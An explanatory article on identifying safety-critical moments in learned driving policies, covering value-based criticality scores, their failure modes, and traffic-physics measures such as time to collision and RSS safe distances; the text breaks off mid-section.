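# Identifying safety-critical states in learned driving policies, and using them to build trust

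## What a driving policy is, and why a few moments matter most

A driving policy is the function that turns what an automated car observes into what the car does next. Engineers used to write that function by hand, as rules or as a penalty formula for a search procedure to minimise. In a learned driving policy, the function is a neural network, and training on recorded or simulated driving sets its parameters. Nobody can work out what the car will do at a given junction by reading those parameters.

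At most moments in a drive, several actions would lead to much the same outcome, but at a few moments the choice of action decides whether the car crashes. Researchers have looked for methods to identify those few moments. An engineer or a passenger could then look at them first, and might better judge how far to trust the car.

### One car on a highway

A small example helps define the terms. Edouard Leurent published highway-env, a set of ten small simulated environments for driving decisions, in 2018, and the Farama Foundation now hosts it. Farama Foundation's *Highway* page lists the default settings for one of these environments, a straight four-lane road with 50 other vehicles. An episode is one drive from start to end. With these settings, it lasts 40 seconds unless the car crashes first, and the policy picks one action a second, so a full episode has 40 decisions.

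Every second the policy receives an observation. By default this is a table with one row each for the car and four neighbours, giving each vehicle's position and speed along and across the road. The state is the whole situation, including what the observation omits. Farama Foundation's *Observations* page shows that the default table leaves out vehicles behind the car, though one of them may be about to hit it. The policy can choose from five actions: move one lane left, move one lane right, go faster, go slower, or change nothing.

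After each action the simulator pays out a reward, a number that tells the training algorithm how well that second went. With the default weights it is

$$r = -1\cdot\text{crash} + 0.4\cdot\frac{v-20}{10} + 0.1\cdot\text{lane},$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second, held between 20 and 30, and *lane* runs from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right. The simulator then rescales the result so that it lies between 0 and 1. The rescaling has a purpose. As Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page explains, a policy that expects negative rewards may do best by crashing early and ending the episode. The formula also has no term for keeping a distance. A policy has to discover in training that distance pays, because the vehicle in front may brake at any time.

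The return is the total reward from a given moment on, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A car in the right-hand lane at 30 m/s earns the maximum reward of 1 per second. With 20 decisions left, its return is 20 without discounting and about 8.8 with $\gamma = 0.9$. With this discount, a crash far in the future has little effect on the return.

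The action value, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return if the car takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. Some formulas instead assume the best possible driving after that action. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) gives one such formula for deep Q-networks, a common training method. The two values can differ a lot. For example, the policy may crash in a narrow gap that a perfect driver would get through safely.

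### Learning by reward and learning by imitation

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error. It acts and collects rewards, and an algorithm shifts the network towards actions that led to higher returns. Because this includes crashing, researchers do most of it in simulators. Besides highway-env, three platforms are common. CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban driving, built on a game engine, that renders streets, weather and pedestrians for the car's simulated cameras. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) trades photorealism for speed and composes endless road scenes from building blocks or imported recordings. nuPlan combines 1,282 hours of recorded human driving from four cities with software that either compares a planner's output with the recording (open-loop testing) or lets the planner's actions change what happens next (closed-loop testing).

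In imitation learning, a network learns from recordings of human drivers to predict what the human did, so it needs no reward. In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) trained one policy by imitation and another by reinforcement learning in the same simulated town. The imitation policy took a camera image and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection", and learned from about 14 hours of human driving to output the human's steering, throttle and brake. The reinforcement learning policy used no human driving. It trained for 10 million steps, roughly 12 days of non-stop driving, on a reward that rose with speed and progress and fell with collision damage and with straying onto the sidewalk or the opposite lane.

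*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known weakness of imitation called compounding error. A small steering mistake takes the car off the human driver's path and into positions that are rare in the recordings, where the next mistake is likely to be larger. Developers try to reduce this problem by adding noise or altered examples to the training data.

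The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation also matters for finding the decisive moments. Delavari and colleagues surveyed around 100 papers on reinforcement learning in CARLA, and over 80% used methods that learn directly from experience, without a model of how the surroundings will respond. Many of those methods train a network that estimates returns, which provides a starting point for ranking moments. A policy trained purely by imitation has no such estimates, so somebody must first define a reward or a harm, and then estimate what each action would lead to.

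### Critical, dangerous and safety-critical states

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), Huang, Bhatia and colleagues call a state critical if the action value varies greatly between actions, with a few good actions and most mediocre or bad. In their highway example, when no vehicle is nearby, it makes no difference whether the car speeds up slightly or drifts a little to one side. But if the vehicle in front brakes hard, the car must slow down at once.

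Two other terms sound similar to this one but have different meanings. A dangerous state is one in which harm is near or likely, whether or not any action can prevent it. A safety-critical state is one in which the choice of action greatly changes the chance of harm. An example using the highway-env weights shows how the three differ. In it, the car from before is in the right-hand lane at 30 m/s, with 20 decisions left and no discounting, and the lane to its left is occupied whenever there is traffic.

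| State | Return after the best action | Return after the worst action | Critical | Dangerous | Safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 20 | about 19.9 | no | no | no |
| Leader brakes hard, and one second's delay means a crash | about 18.7 | about 0.3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Crash within the next second, whatever the car does | about 0.3 | about 0.1 | no | yes | no |

On the empty road, the worst choice loses one second of driving at 25 m/s. Behind the braking leader, the right choice loses perhaps five seconds at 20 m/s, and any other choice ends the episode and loses all the return that would have followed. In the last row, every choice has a very low return, so the choice between them hardly matters. A method that ranks moments by low expected return would put this row at the top, although it is a poor place to look for a driving mistake because any mistake came earlier.

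The last row describes what roboticists call an inevitable collision state. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) recounts that Fraichard and Asama used the term for a state in which every path the robot could still take ends in a collision. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts an object into a car's path, uses a practical test that leaves out steering. It counts a collision as unavoidable if steady braking of up to 8 m/s² along the original path cannot prevent it within four seconds. Such cases occurred only at a look-ahead time of half a second, where they made up 22% of the samples in one dataset and 28% in the other.

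*Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) describes a wider search, over every combination of braking, accelerating and swerving that the tyres' grip allows. The search takes the other vehicles' later movements from the recording, so it can also find escapes that only a driver who knew those movements in advance could have used. What a good driver could have avoided lies somewhere between those two tests, and whether a state counts as "dangerous only" or "safety-critical" depends on the test used.

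Whether a state is safety-critical also depends on the definition of harm. If harm means any collision, nothing can be done in the last row. If it means injury, the state becomes safety-critical again, because braking slows the impact and a slower impact hurts people less. The highway-env reward doesn't account for this. Its formula scores a crash at 30 m/s slightly *higher* than one at 20 m/s, because it still rewards speed in a crash.

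That is one of several ways in which critical and safety-critical states differ. If the reward is for reaching a destination, the last second before a motorway exit can be critical but harmless. A state can also matter for safety without being critical. Dosovitskiy and colleagues let their agents ignore traffic lights and had no term for them in the reward, so running a red light on an empty street didn't lower the policy's return. Episode length also affects how critical a state appears. If the return stops at the time limit, a crash with 20 decisions left lowers the highway car's return by almost 20 points, while the same crash in the final second lowers it by about 0.7. Action values depend on the reward, so somebody has to check separately that the reward measures harm.

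### Why an average is not enough

The simplest reason to search for such moments is that there are too many states to inspect. In the highway example, each observation has 20 numbers, which give the position and speed of five vehicles along two axes. Rounding each number to just ten levels still leaves $10^{20}$ possible observations. Checking a million of them every second would take about three million years, and a camera image contains far more numbers than this toy example.

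People usually get a summary instead. Huang and colleagues imagine a passenger who hears that a car has driven more than a million miles without causing an accident. She cannot tell from that figure which situations the car still fails to handle, and finding out during a drive may be too late. The average also depends on where the car drove. Karnchanachari and colleagues complain that monotonous lane-following dominates the usual evaluations of planners, so they sorted their recordings into 73 types of scenario.

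Crashes are too rare to fill the gap. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) reports 10,000 simulated runs in which the vehicle ahead of a modeled human driver slowed down. Nine ended in a collision. When another vehicle cut in, 24 of 10,000 did. When the car came up behind a slower vehicle, none did, and a refined estimate put the chance at about 2.6 in a million, so a tester would need close to 400,000 ordinary runs to expect a single crash. Crash counts miss safety-critical states that didn't end in a collision, and many of the other runs may well have included one because the simulated driver braked in time. A method that finds these states can therefore learn from drives that ended safely.

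### Trust and reliance

The second use of these moments is to help people decide when to leave the driving to the car. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Over-trust exceeds the system's abilities, and under-trust, which Lee and See call "distrust", falls short of them. Their example of over-trust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of under-trust is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) applies this to cars, where a driver who distrusts a good system keeps driving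 manually and may drive less safely than the system would have.

A person's overall level of trust in a system can be right on average and still not help them decide when to rely on it. Lee and See also ask how specific trust is, meaning whether a person trusts some functions of a system and doubts others. This is the aspect of trust to which safety-critical states are most directly relevant. A passenger who has seen a car stop for people on marked crossings, but has never seen it react to someone crossing elsewhere, has reason to trust it at marked crossings and watch it elsewhere.

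Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, in this case whether people leave the system in control or take over. Lee and See distinguish the two because workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. A driver who trusts the car may still take the wheel because she enjoys driving, and a tired driver may leave the car in control despite doubting it. A questionnaire after a demonstration measures only reported trust, but safety depends on whether the driver takes over. Huang and colleagues measured both trust and reliance in their user studies.

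### The kinds of evidence

No single method settles which moments matter. The easiest place to start is the policy's own value estimates, which show which choices look decisive by the standard of its training. These estimates can be wrong, so researchers also identify moments that look dangerous from outside, based on the physics of speed and distance or the views of human judges. To test whether a different action would have changed the outcome, they use replays, in which a simulator restarts the drive from the same moment with another action. They can also test whether the right moments were marked by intervening on the policy, spoiling the car's actions at those moments and checking whether this does more damage than spoiling them elsewhere.

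Explanation methods try to show why the car acted as it did in a critical moment. User studies then test whether people who see the moments or the explanations come to trust the better policy and take over at the right times. Almost all of this work takes place in simulation, so records from public roads are the main check on whether the moments that decide a simulated drive are also the ones in which real cars crash.

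## Scores computed from the policy's own value estimates

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the return from each action the car could take now, and the car takes the action with the highest estimate. Other common methods train a separate network, called a critic, to estimate the same values while the policy learns. In both cases an engineer can record the estimates at every moment of a drive without extra simulation. A criticality score is a single number that measures how far apart the estimates are at one moment. Several such scores exist, and they can rank the same moments differently.

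### Range, gap to the mean, and variance

The simplest score is the best action value minus the worst:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) used $I(s)$ to decide when a trained game-playing agent should advise one that was just starting to learn the same task. The teacher could name the right action only a fixed number of times, so it saved its advice for states where $I(s)$ passed a threshold. In Pac-Man, the teacher's $I(s)$ peaked periodically, which fits a game where some moves lose everything and most are trivial.

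Torrey and Taylor took the formula from Clouse, who had interpreted the same gap as a sign of a learner's confidence. They argued that the gap is a better measure of importance when the values come from a fully trained agent. In a half-trained agent, a large gap may only reflect what the agent happens to have tried.

The range depends only on the highest and lowest action values. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, point out that it can be the same whether the values are spread evenly or all but one are close to the top. This matters in driving because at least one action is nearly always terrible. If a car in the right-hand lane can steer into a barrier, the range is large even when every other action is fine.

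Huang and colleagues instead subtract the mean, and call a state critical if

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a threshold. The left-hand side is the return that the car would lose, on average, by picking one action at random with equal chances. This assumes that every action is an equally likely mistake, so the list of actions affects the result. Huang and colleagues' car had a continuous steering control, which they cut into 200 equal steps. If somebody widened the range to include more violent swerves, the mean would drop and most states would look more critical, although nothing on the road had changed.

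The third score is the variance of the values across actions:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a \left(Q(s,a)-\bar{Q}(s)\right)^2,$$

where $\bar{Q}(s)$ is the mean. Taylor and colleagues proposed it as a replacement for the range. Spielberg and Azaria (2018), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, describe criticality as proportional to this variance, but for the *optimal* action values, which assume perfect play afterwards. They didn't compute it. In their experiments a person or a rule of thumb supplied a number between 0 and 1, much as a driving instructor tells a pupil to watch out without saying which way to steer. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, did use learned values. Their agents kept to the best-known action where the variance was high and experimented elsewhere.

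Taylor and colleagues warn that squaring gives extra weight to extreme values and makes the threshold harder to tune, and they offer the mean absolute deviation as an alternative. Squaring also changes the units. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten, the gap to the mean grows tenfold and the variance a hundredfold, so a threshold from one project is useless in another. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in their driving study by taking the 10% of states with the highest scores, but this rule marks 10% of states as critical even when the whole drive is calm.

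### Three moments on a highway

An invented example shows how much the choice of score matters. A car has five actions, and their values are listed in the order slower, idle, faster, left, right.

| State | Action values | Best minus worst | Best minus mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes hard | 10, 2, 0, 1, 2 | 10 | 7 | 12.8 |
| Steady following, with neighbours on both sides | 9, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 6.2 | 21.76 |
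| Crash unavoidable | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first state, where the leader brakes, the mean is 3 and the best action beats it by 7. The squared distances from the mean are 49, 1, 9, 4 and 1, so the variance is 64/5 = 12.8. In the second state, steady following, two actions are good and three cause a crash. The range can't separate the two states. The gap between the best action and the mean ranks the braking state higher, while the variance ranks steady following much higher.

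The reason is easiest to see in a simplified case. Suppose that a share $p$ of the actions is good and that each good action is worth $G$ more than each bad one. Then

$$\text{best minus mean} = G(1-p), \qquad \text{variance} = G^2\,p(1-p).$$

With five actions and $G = 10$, the gap to the mean falls steadily from 8 to 2 as the number of good actions rises from one to four. The variance over the same range is 16, 24, 24 and 16, so a state with only one safe action gets the same score as a state with only one fatal action. A driver is far more likely to go wrong when only one action is safe, so the gap to the mean is better for finding possible mistakes.

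This score is still a crude guide, because a trained policy doesn't make mistakes at random. When the car ahead brakes, the policy will hardly ever speed up, but it may well hold its speed for a second too long. A more useful score would weight each action by how likely the policy is to take it by mistake, but this requires estimating those probabilities.

All three scores are zero for the unavoidable crash, which is correct if the aim is to find decisions that mattered. This also suggests that, after a crash, an investigator could look for the mistake at the last moment in the recording with a high score. Finding the moments when passengers were in danger requires a different measure.

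### Policy entropy

Huang and colleagues also define a score that doesn't need action values. Many policies output a probability for each action, and entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s)$$

With five actions, the entropy ranges from 0, when the policy always picks the same action, to about 1.61, when all five are equally likely. A state counts as critical if its entropy is *below* a threshold, meaning that the policy strongly prefers a few actions.

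Entropy identifies critical states only if training encourages the policy to act randomly where the choice of action matters little. On the empty road in the earlier example, the return is 20 after the best action and about 19.9 after the worst. An agent trained only to maximise its return gains nothing by choosing the worse action, so it may end up choosing the same action every time, with zero entropy, just as it does behind a braking car. Huang and colleagues note that ordinary training can make all states look critical in this way.

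They therefore used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward at every step:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(R_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\right)\right]$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much return the agent will give up for the bonus. In theory, the best policy for this objective picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $Q$ now includes future bonuses. If the values in the table include these bonuses and $\alpha$ is 2, the entropy is about 0.27 behind the braking leader, 0.74 in steady following and 1.61 before the unavoidable crash. The gap to the mean ranks the three states in the same order.

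In trained policies, the two scores can disagree. Huang and colleagues used soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy method that trains a policy and a critic together, so they could compare the scores. They found the action values more reliable, because a policy can exploit quirks of the environment to collect the randomness bonus. Their example is action clipping. If the simulator treats every steering command beyond the limit as full lock, the policy can vary its commands widely beyond that limit without changing what the car does. The entropy is then high even though the policy has in effect chosen a single action, perhaps in an emergency where no other action would work.

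Without that kind of training, the relationship can even reverse. *CARL* (2025) studies language-model agents that carry out tasks in many steps. The states where the choice mattered most had clearly *higher* entropy, so the method uses high entropy as an easily computed sign of criticality. This is probably because the agents spread their probabilities where training hasn't settled on an answer, and some of those steps decide the outcome. Anyone using entropy on a driving policy therefore has to check first whether its critical states have higher or lower entropy.

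### Values for actions the car doesn't take

Every value-based score depends on value estimates for actions the policy rejects. For example, a trained car brakes when the car ahead brakes, so its recent experience contains almost nothing about what happens if it speeds up instead. The value estimate for speeding up therefore has to come from a source other than recent experience.

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, show where. To a first approximation, one training update changes the action values like this:

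$$Q_{\text{new}} \approx Q + \eta\,K D\,(\mathcal{T}^*Q - Q)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the bracket is the gap between the current estimates and the improved training targets. $D$ holds the frequency of each combination of state and action in the training data. $K$ describes how much a correction to one combination changes the values of others, which happens because a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. A combination that never appears in the data has a frequency of zero, so its value changes only through corrections to other combinations. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting mistakes extrapolation error, and warns that the estimates may be arbitrarily bad where there is too little similar data.

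Researchers usually worry about overestimated action values when an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. *For SALE* (2023) gives the standard reason for not worrying when the agent can interact with its environment, which is that the agent keeps collecting data on the actions it chooses. This protects the driving but can still leave the score wrong. If the network rates a fatal action as the best one, the agent will try it, crash, and correct the estimate. If the network rates it slightly below the best one, the agent never chooses it on purpose, and only the remaining random exploration can expose the mistake.

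The braking example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the values drift from 10, 2, 0, 1, 2 to 10, 8, 8, 8, 8. The car still brakes, and its reward doesn't change. But the gap between the highest value and the mean falls from 7 to 1.6, and the variance falls by 95%, from 12.8 to 0.64.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes a more serious version, where the driving suffers too. A DQN learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experiences. Once an agent has learned to avoid catastrophes, they make up less and less of its training data, until the network no longer predicts how bad they are and the agent runs into them again. Lipton and colleagues found this even in toy problems. Their remedy was to train a second network to predict catastrophes a few steps ahead, using equal numbers of dangerous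 and safe states and never deleting the dangerous ones. This helped only when the second network predicted far enough ahead, because with too short a horizon it flagged only states where the catastrophe was already inevitable.

### Does a policy unlearn what is critical?

Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the variance score during training. They compared two schedules for reducing exploration, the share of actions the agent picks at random. One lowered it along a fixed curve, and the other, an adaptive schedule, lowered it only when the average reward improved. They trained five DQN agents per schedule in each of two environments.

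The first environment was a maze with two cliffs and a narrow gap between them. The agent lost 1 point for falling off a cliff and earned 10 for reaching the goal. Over 2,000 episodes, both groups learned to reach the goal about equally well, and rewards levelled off at around episode 1,200. In heatmaps of the variance, drawn for one agent per schedule, the area around the gap stood out early in training. By the later checkpoints it had faded with the fixed schedule but remained visible with the adaptive one.

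In the second environment, highway-env, the researchers built four scenes by hand in which surrounding traffic left the car few safe options, and computed the variance in each scene at regular checkpoints. With the fixed schedule, the average variance rose for roughly the first 1,000 episodes and then fell in all four scenes, sharply in two, while the reward kept improving. With the adaptive schedule, the average variance kept rising in three scenes and fell in the fourth after episode 1,500. Both groups ended with similar rewards.

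Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues conclude that agents can "unlearn" criticality, and that such an agent deserves less trust even if it performs well. Alternatively, the agents' estimates for rejected actions may have become inaccurate, as in the example of the drifting values.

In the maze, the gap is 0.3 units high and each move is 0.5 units long, so any move up or down inside it ends the episode on a cliff with a return of −1, however well the agent plays otherwise. A move to the right leads towards the goal, and its true value rises as the agent gets better at reaching the goal. The true variance in the gap should therefore not fall as long as the reward doesn't drop. If the network's variance did fall there, its estimates had probably become worse, and the gap was still as critical as before.

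It is less certain that the variance at the gap did fall. The heatmaps are normalised, so the gap could have faded only because the variance grew elsewhere in the maze. The maps also show a single agent for each schedule.

A shortage of data doesn't explain the difference between the schedules, either. Both groups visited the gap about equally often, roughly 5,700 times per agent with the fixed schedule and 6,000 with the adaptive one. But the agents on the fixed schedule kept choosing the fatal moves, up and down, for about 750 episodes, while those on the adaptive schedule strongly preferred left and right. The fixed group therefore had more experience of falling, yet its heatmap was the one that faded. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that "targeted" diversity of experience is what matters, and that longer episodes gave the adaptive group more of it, but their experiment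 doesn't test this separately. Timing may also matter, since the fixed group's falls came early and could have left the 50,000-step replay buffer, but the adaptive group had few recent falls too.

The highway results have a third possible explanation. A wrong move on the highway doesn't always end the episode at once, and its true value depends on how well the policy drives afterwards. A policy at episode 1,000 might crash after staying in its lane a second too long, while the same policy at episode 2,000 might have learned to avoid the crash by braking. The variance would then fall because the choice had become less important for the later policy, rather than through unlearning.

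Replaying the scenes could distinguish these explanations. At each checkpoint, an engineer would restart the four scenes with each of the five actions, let the policy drive from there, and compare the returns with the network's estimates. If the wrong actions still led to low returns even though their estimated values had risen, the estimates were wrong. If the returns had risen too, the policy had learned to recover. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues report no such comparison, but they warn that high variance may reflect the network's uncertainty rather than criticality, which casts some doubt on both the early rise and the later fall.

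Having several critics makes it easier to check uncertainty without a replay. *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures* (Soffair and Katz, 2026) trained several critics at once and treated the standard deviation of their estimates as a sign of unreliability. It lowered the training targets wherever the critics disagreed, which improved returns on simulated walking and running robots. The same measure could filter criticality scores. If the critics disagree about the value of a lane change, a large gap between the estimated values of the actions is weak evidence that the state is critical. Soffair and Katz didn't try this, and the filter would miss mistakes that all the critics share, which are probably common when critics are trained on the same data.

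"Unlearned" is too strong a word for this evidence, but the study does show that a policy's variance score can change a lot while its driving performance stays the same. An engineer who computes the score only at the end of training could miss states that the same agent's score would have identified a thousand episodes earlier.

### Hazards that the policy misses

The most general weakness of these scores is that they come from the policy under examination. If the policy hasn't learned that a state is dangerous, its value estimates there are flat, so the scores miss the states an engineer most needs to find.

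The hazard may be missing from the observation. The network computes its values from the observation alone, so two situations with the same observation always get the same score. In one of the four highway scenes in the 2025 study, the car had to avoid slowing down because there were vehicles behind it. Highway-env's default observation leaves out vehicles behind the car, so an agent trained on it could not learn to distinguish that scene from one with an empty road behind.

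The policy may also observe the hazard but have no incentive to respond to it, like the CARLA agents whose reward ignored traffic lights. The hazard may never have come up in training, like a pedestrian on a simulated motorway, in which case the value estimates are extrapolated from other situations.

The score can also fail, less obviously, when the values are accurate. Suppose a policy brakes behind the braking leader, then speeds up again a second later and hits it anyway. Its true action values might be 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, because braking only postpones the crash. The gap between the highest value and the mean is 0.8, compared with 7 for a competent driver. The low score correctly reflects how little the first choice mattered to *this policy*, but it hides a state in which a better driver would have avoided the crash. Spielberg and Azaria's definition avoids this problem by using optimal values,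 but nobody knows those values in real traffic.

Huang and colleagues see a use for such omissions. If a car's critical states include pedestrians on crossings but no red lights, a person who knows how to drive might notice and refuse to ride in it. They concede that this puts a heavy burden on the viewer, who has to work out from a few examples what else the policy would treat as critical. Their driving study shows how few the examples are. They recorded 10,000 time steps per policy, took the 1,000 with the highest scores, sorted these into ten clusters of similar states, and showed the top state from each. A hazard that is missing from ten pictures may be one that the policy ignores, or it may have been in a cluster that a different state represented. (Viewers in their first study, with the game Pong, reacted much more strongly to wrong actions than to missing states.)

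One partial remedy is to take the values from a different agent. Torrey and Taylor's scheme uses the teacher's values to decide which of the student's states matter. In one version, the student announces its next action, and the teacher steps in only if the state is important *and* the action is wrong. A safety engineer would want to check both conditions too. But a second driving agent trained in the same simulator, on the same reward, will probably miss the same hazards. Independent checks need a different source, such as experts' labels or measurements of the reward actually lost when an agent departs from its policy, which Grushin and colleagues call true criticality in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

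### What is lost with imitation

A policy trained purely by imitation has no action values, so none of the value-based scores can be computed from it directly. Many imitation policies output probabilities, so their entropy can be computed, but it measures how much the recorded drivers differed from one another. It can't replace the value-based scores, because imitation training doesn't reward randomness where the choice is unimportant.

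An imitation policy's entropy would sometimes be low in critical states and high in safe ones. Nearly all drivers brake behind a braking leader, for example, while their speeds vary widely on an empty road. But if half of the recorded drivers swerved around an obstacle and the other half braked, the entropy would be high even though doing nothing would cause a crash. At a simple bend, where everyone steers the same way at the same speed, it would be low even though a small deviation does no harm. Some imitation policies also output a single steering angle, which has no entropy.

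A developer could choose a reward and train a critic on the recordings afterwards. But competent drivers almost never accelerate towards a braking car, so the recordings contain almost no information about the actions that the score has to compare with the right one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why Q-learning, the common training method, makes this worse. It computes its targets using the highest estimated value among all possible next actions, including actions that nobody in the data took. If one of those estimates is too high, the algorithm selects it and passes the error back to earlier states. An agent in a simulator would eventually try the overrated action and correct its estimate, but a critic trained only on recordings can't. It may therefore rate a fatal action as highly as braking and give the moment a score near zero.

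## Scores from traffic physics and from human judgement

An engineer can also score a moment without the policy's value estimates, either by using the vehicles' positions and speeds or by asking people to judge a recording. These scores work equally well for an imitation policy, and they can rise for a hazard the policy has never learned about. Road-safety researchers call the physical scores surrogate safety measures because they stand in for crashes, which are too rare to count.

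Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) reviewed more than 35 of these measures in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*. They define criticality as the combined risk to everyone involved if the situation continues. This is closer to danger than to criticality in Huang and colleagues' sense, because the risk can be high whatever the car does next.

### Time to collision

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. For one car following another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

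$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_r - v_f},$$

where $d$ is the gap, $v_r$ the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the front car. A car that is 30 m behind its leader and closing at 10 m/s has a TTC of 3 seconds.

Because TTC assumes constant speeds, it can miss a serious danger. Suppose a car follows 10 m behind its leader and both drive at 30 m/s. The closing speed is zero, so the TTC is infinite, just as on an empty road. Then the leader brakes at 6 m/s², and the car behind takes one second to react. By then the gap has shrunk to 7 m and the closing speed has grown to 6 m/s, so the TTC is only 1.2 seconds. If the rear car now brakes only as hard as the leader, it will hit the leader 1.2 seconds later. To avoid the crash, it would have to brake at about 8.6 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road.

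Time headway, the gap divided by the rear car's speed, is only a third of a second here, so it gives a warning from the start. Westhofen and colleagues note that regulators in several countries use it for recommendations and fines.

Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, show how rarely TTC gets low on a motorway. Using drone recordings of traffic, they simulated a simple emergency brake that acted when the TTC fell below 1.6 seconds. It never activated in 35,961 km of motorway driving, while the intersection recordings covered 602 km and yielded 169 activations that they could evaluate. Cars at similar speeds seldom have a short TTC, however closely they follow each other, so an engineer who searches motorway recordings by TTC alone may find nothing.

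TTC can also be infinite at junctions, where the paths of two cars cross but the cars wouldn't reach the crossing point at exactly the same time. Westhofen and colleagues note that this happens often when the calculation treats each car as a single point. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes two-dimensional versions of TTC that predict the movement of each road user's whole outline and calculate when two outlines first overlap. These versions also cover turns and lane changes, but a predicted near miss still has no finite TTC.

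### Post-encroachment time

Post-encroachment time (PET) measures near misses directly, as the time between one road user leaving a shared piece of road and another entering it. If a pedestrian steps out of a car's path and the car reaches that spot 0.8 seconds later, the PET is 0.8 seconds.

Analysts can calculate post-encroachment time (PET) only after both road users have passed, so it is useful for sorting recordings but not for warning a driver. It also requires both to cross the same spot. In a track experiment with pedestrians and an automated vehicle, *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) could compute PET only for people who crossed in front of the vehicle, and relied on time-to-collision (TTC) for those who stopped short. A driver who brakes hard and one who never notices the pedestrian can both produce a PET of 0.8 seconds.

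### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules from the company Mobileye. Instead of assuming constant speeds, it assumes that the car in front may brake hard at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derive the shortest distance at which the car behind can still stop in time:

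$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

Here $\rho$ is the rear car's response time and $a_{\text{acc}}$ is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or more, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ or less. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

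Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, so the following numbers are only an illustration. With both cars at 30 m/s, a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, the formula gives

$$30 + 1 + 128 - 56.25 \approx 103\ \text{m}.$$

The car that was 10 m behind its leader is therefore much too close, although its TTC is infinite. But the safe distance depends heavily on the chosen values. If the rear car can also brake at 8 m/s² and doesn't accelerate while reacting, 30 m is enough. If the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance would be 159 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that cautious values make the rule safer but can make driving so defensive that it obstructs traffic.

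RSS calls a situation on a single lane dangerous when the gap is shorter than this distance. The rear car must then keep within the acceleration limit while it reacts, and brake at $b_{\min}$ or more afterwards. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rules for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other. Westhofen and colleagues caution that RSS leaves out some cases, including slopes, changing road surfaces and sensor errors.

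The proof means that when a situation first becomes dangerous in this sense, the right response still prevents a crash. If the car doesn't respond, the situation stays labelled dangerous until the crash, including the last moments, when no response can prevent it.

### Whether braking can still prevent the crash

Some of the measures in Westhofen and colleagues' review do take the car's options into account. If the front car keeps its speed, the deceleration that the rear car needs is

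$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{(v_r-v_f)^2}{2d}.$$

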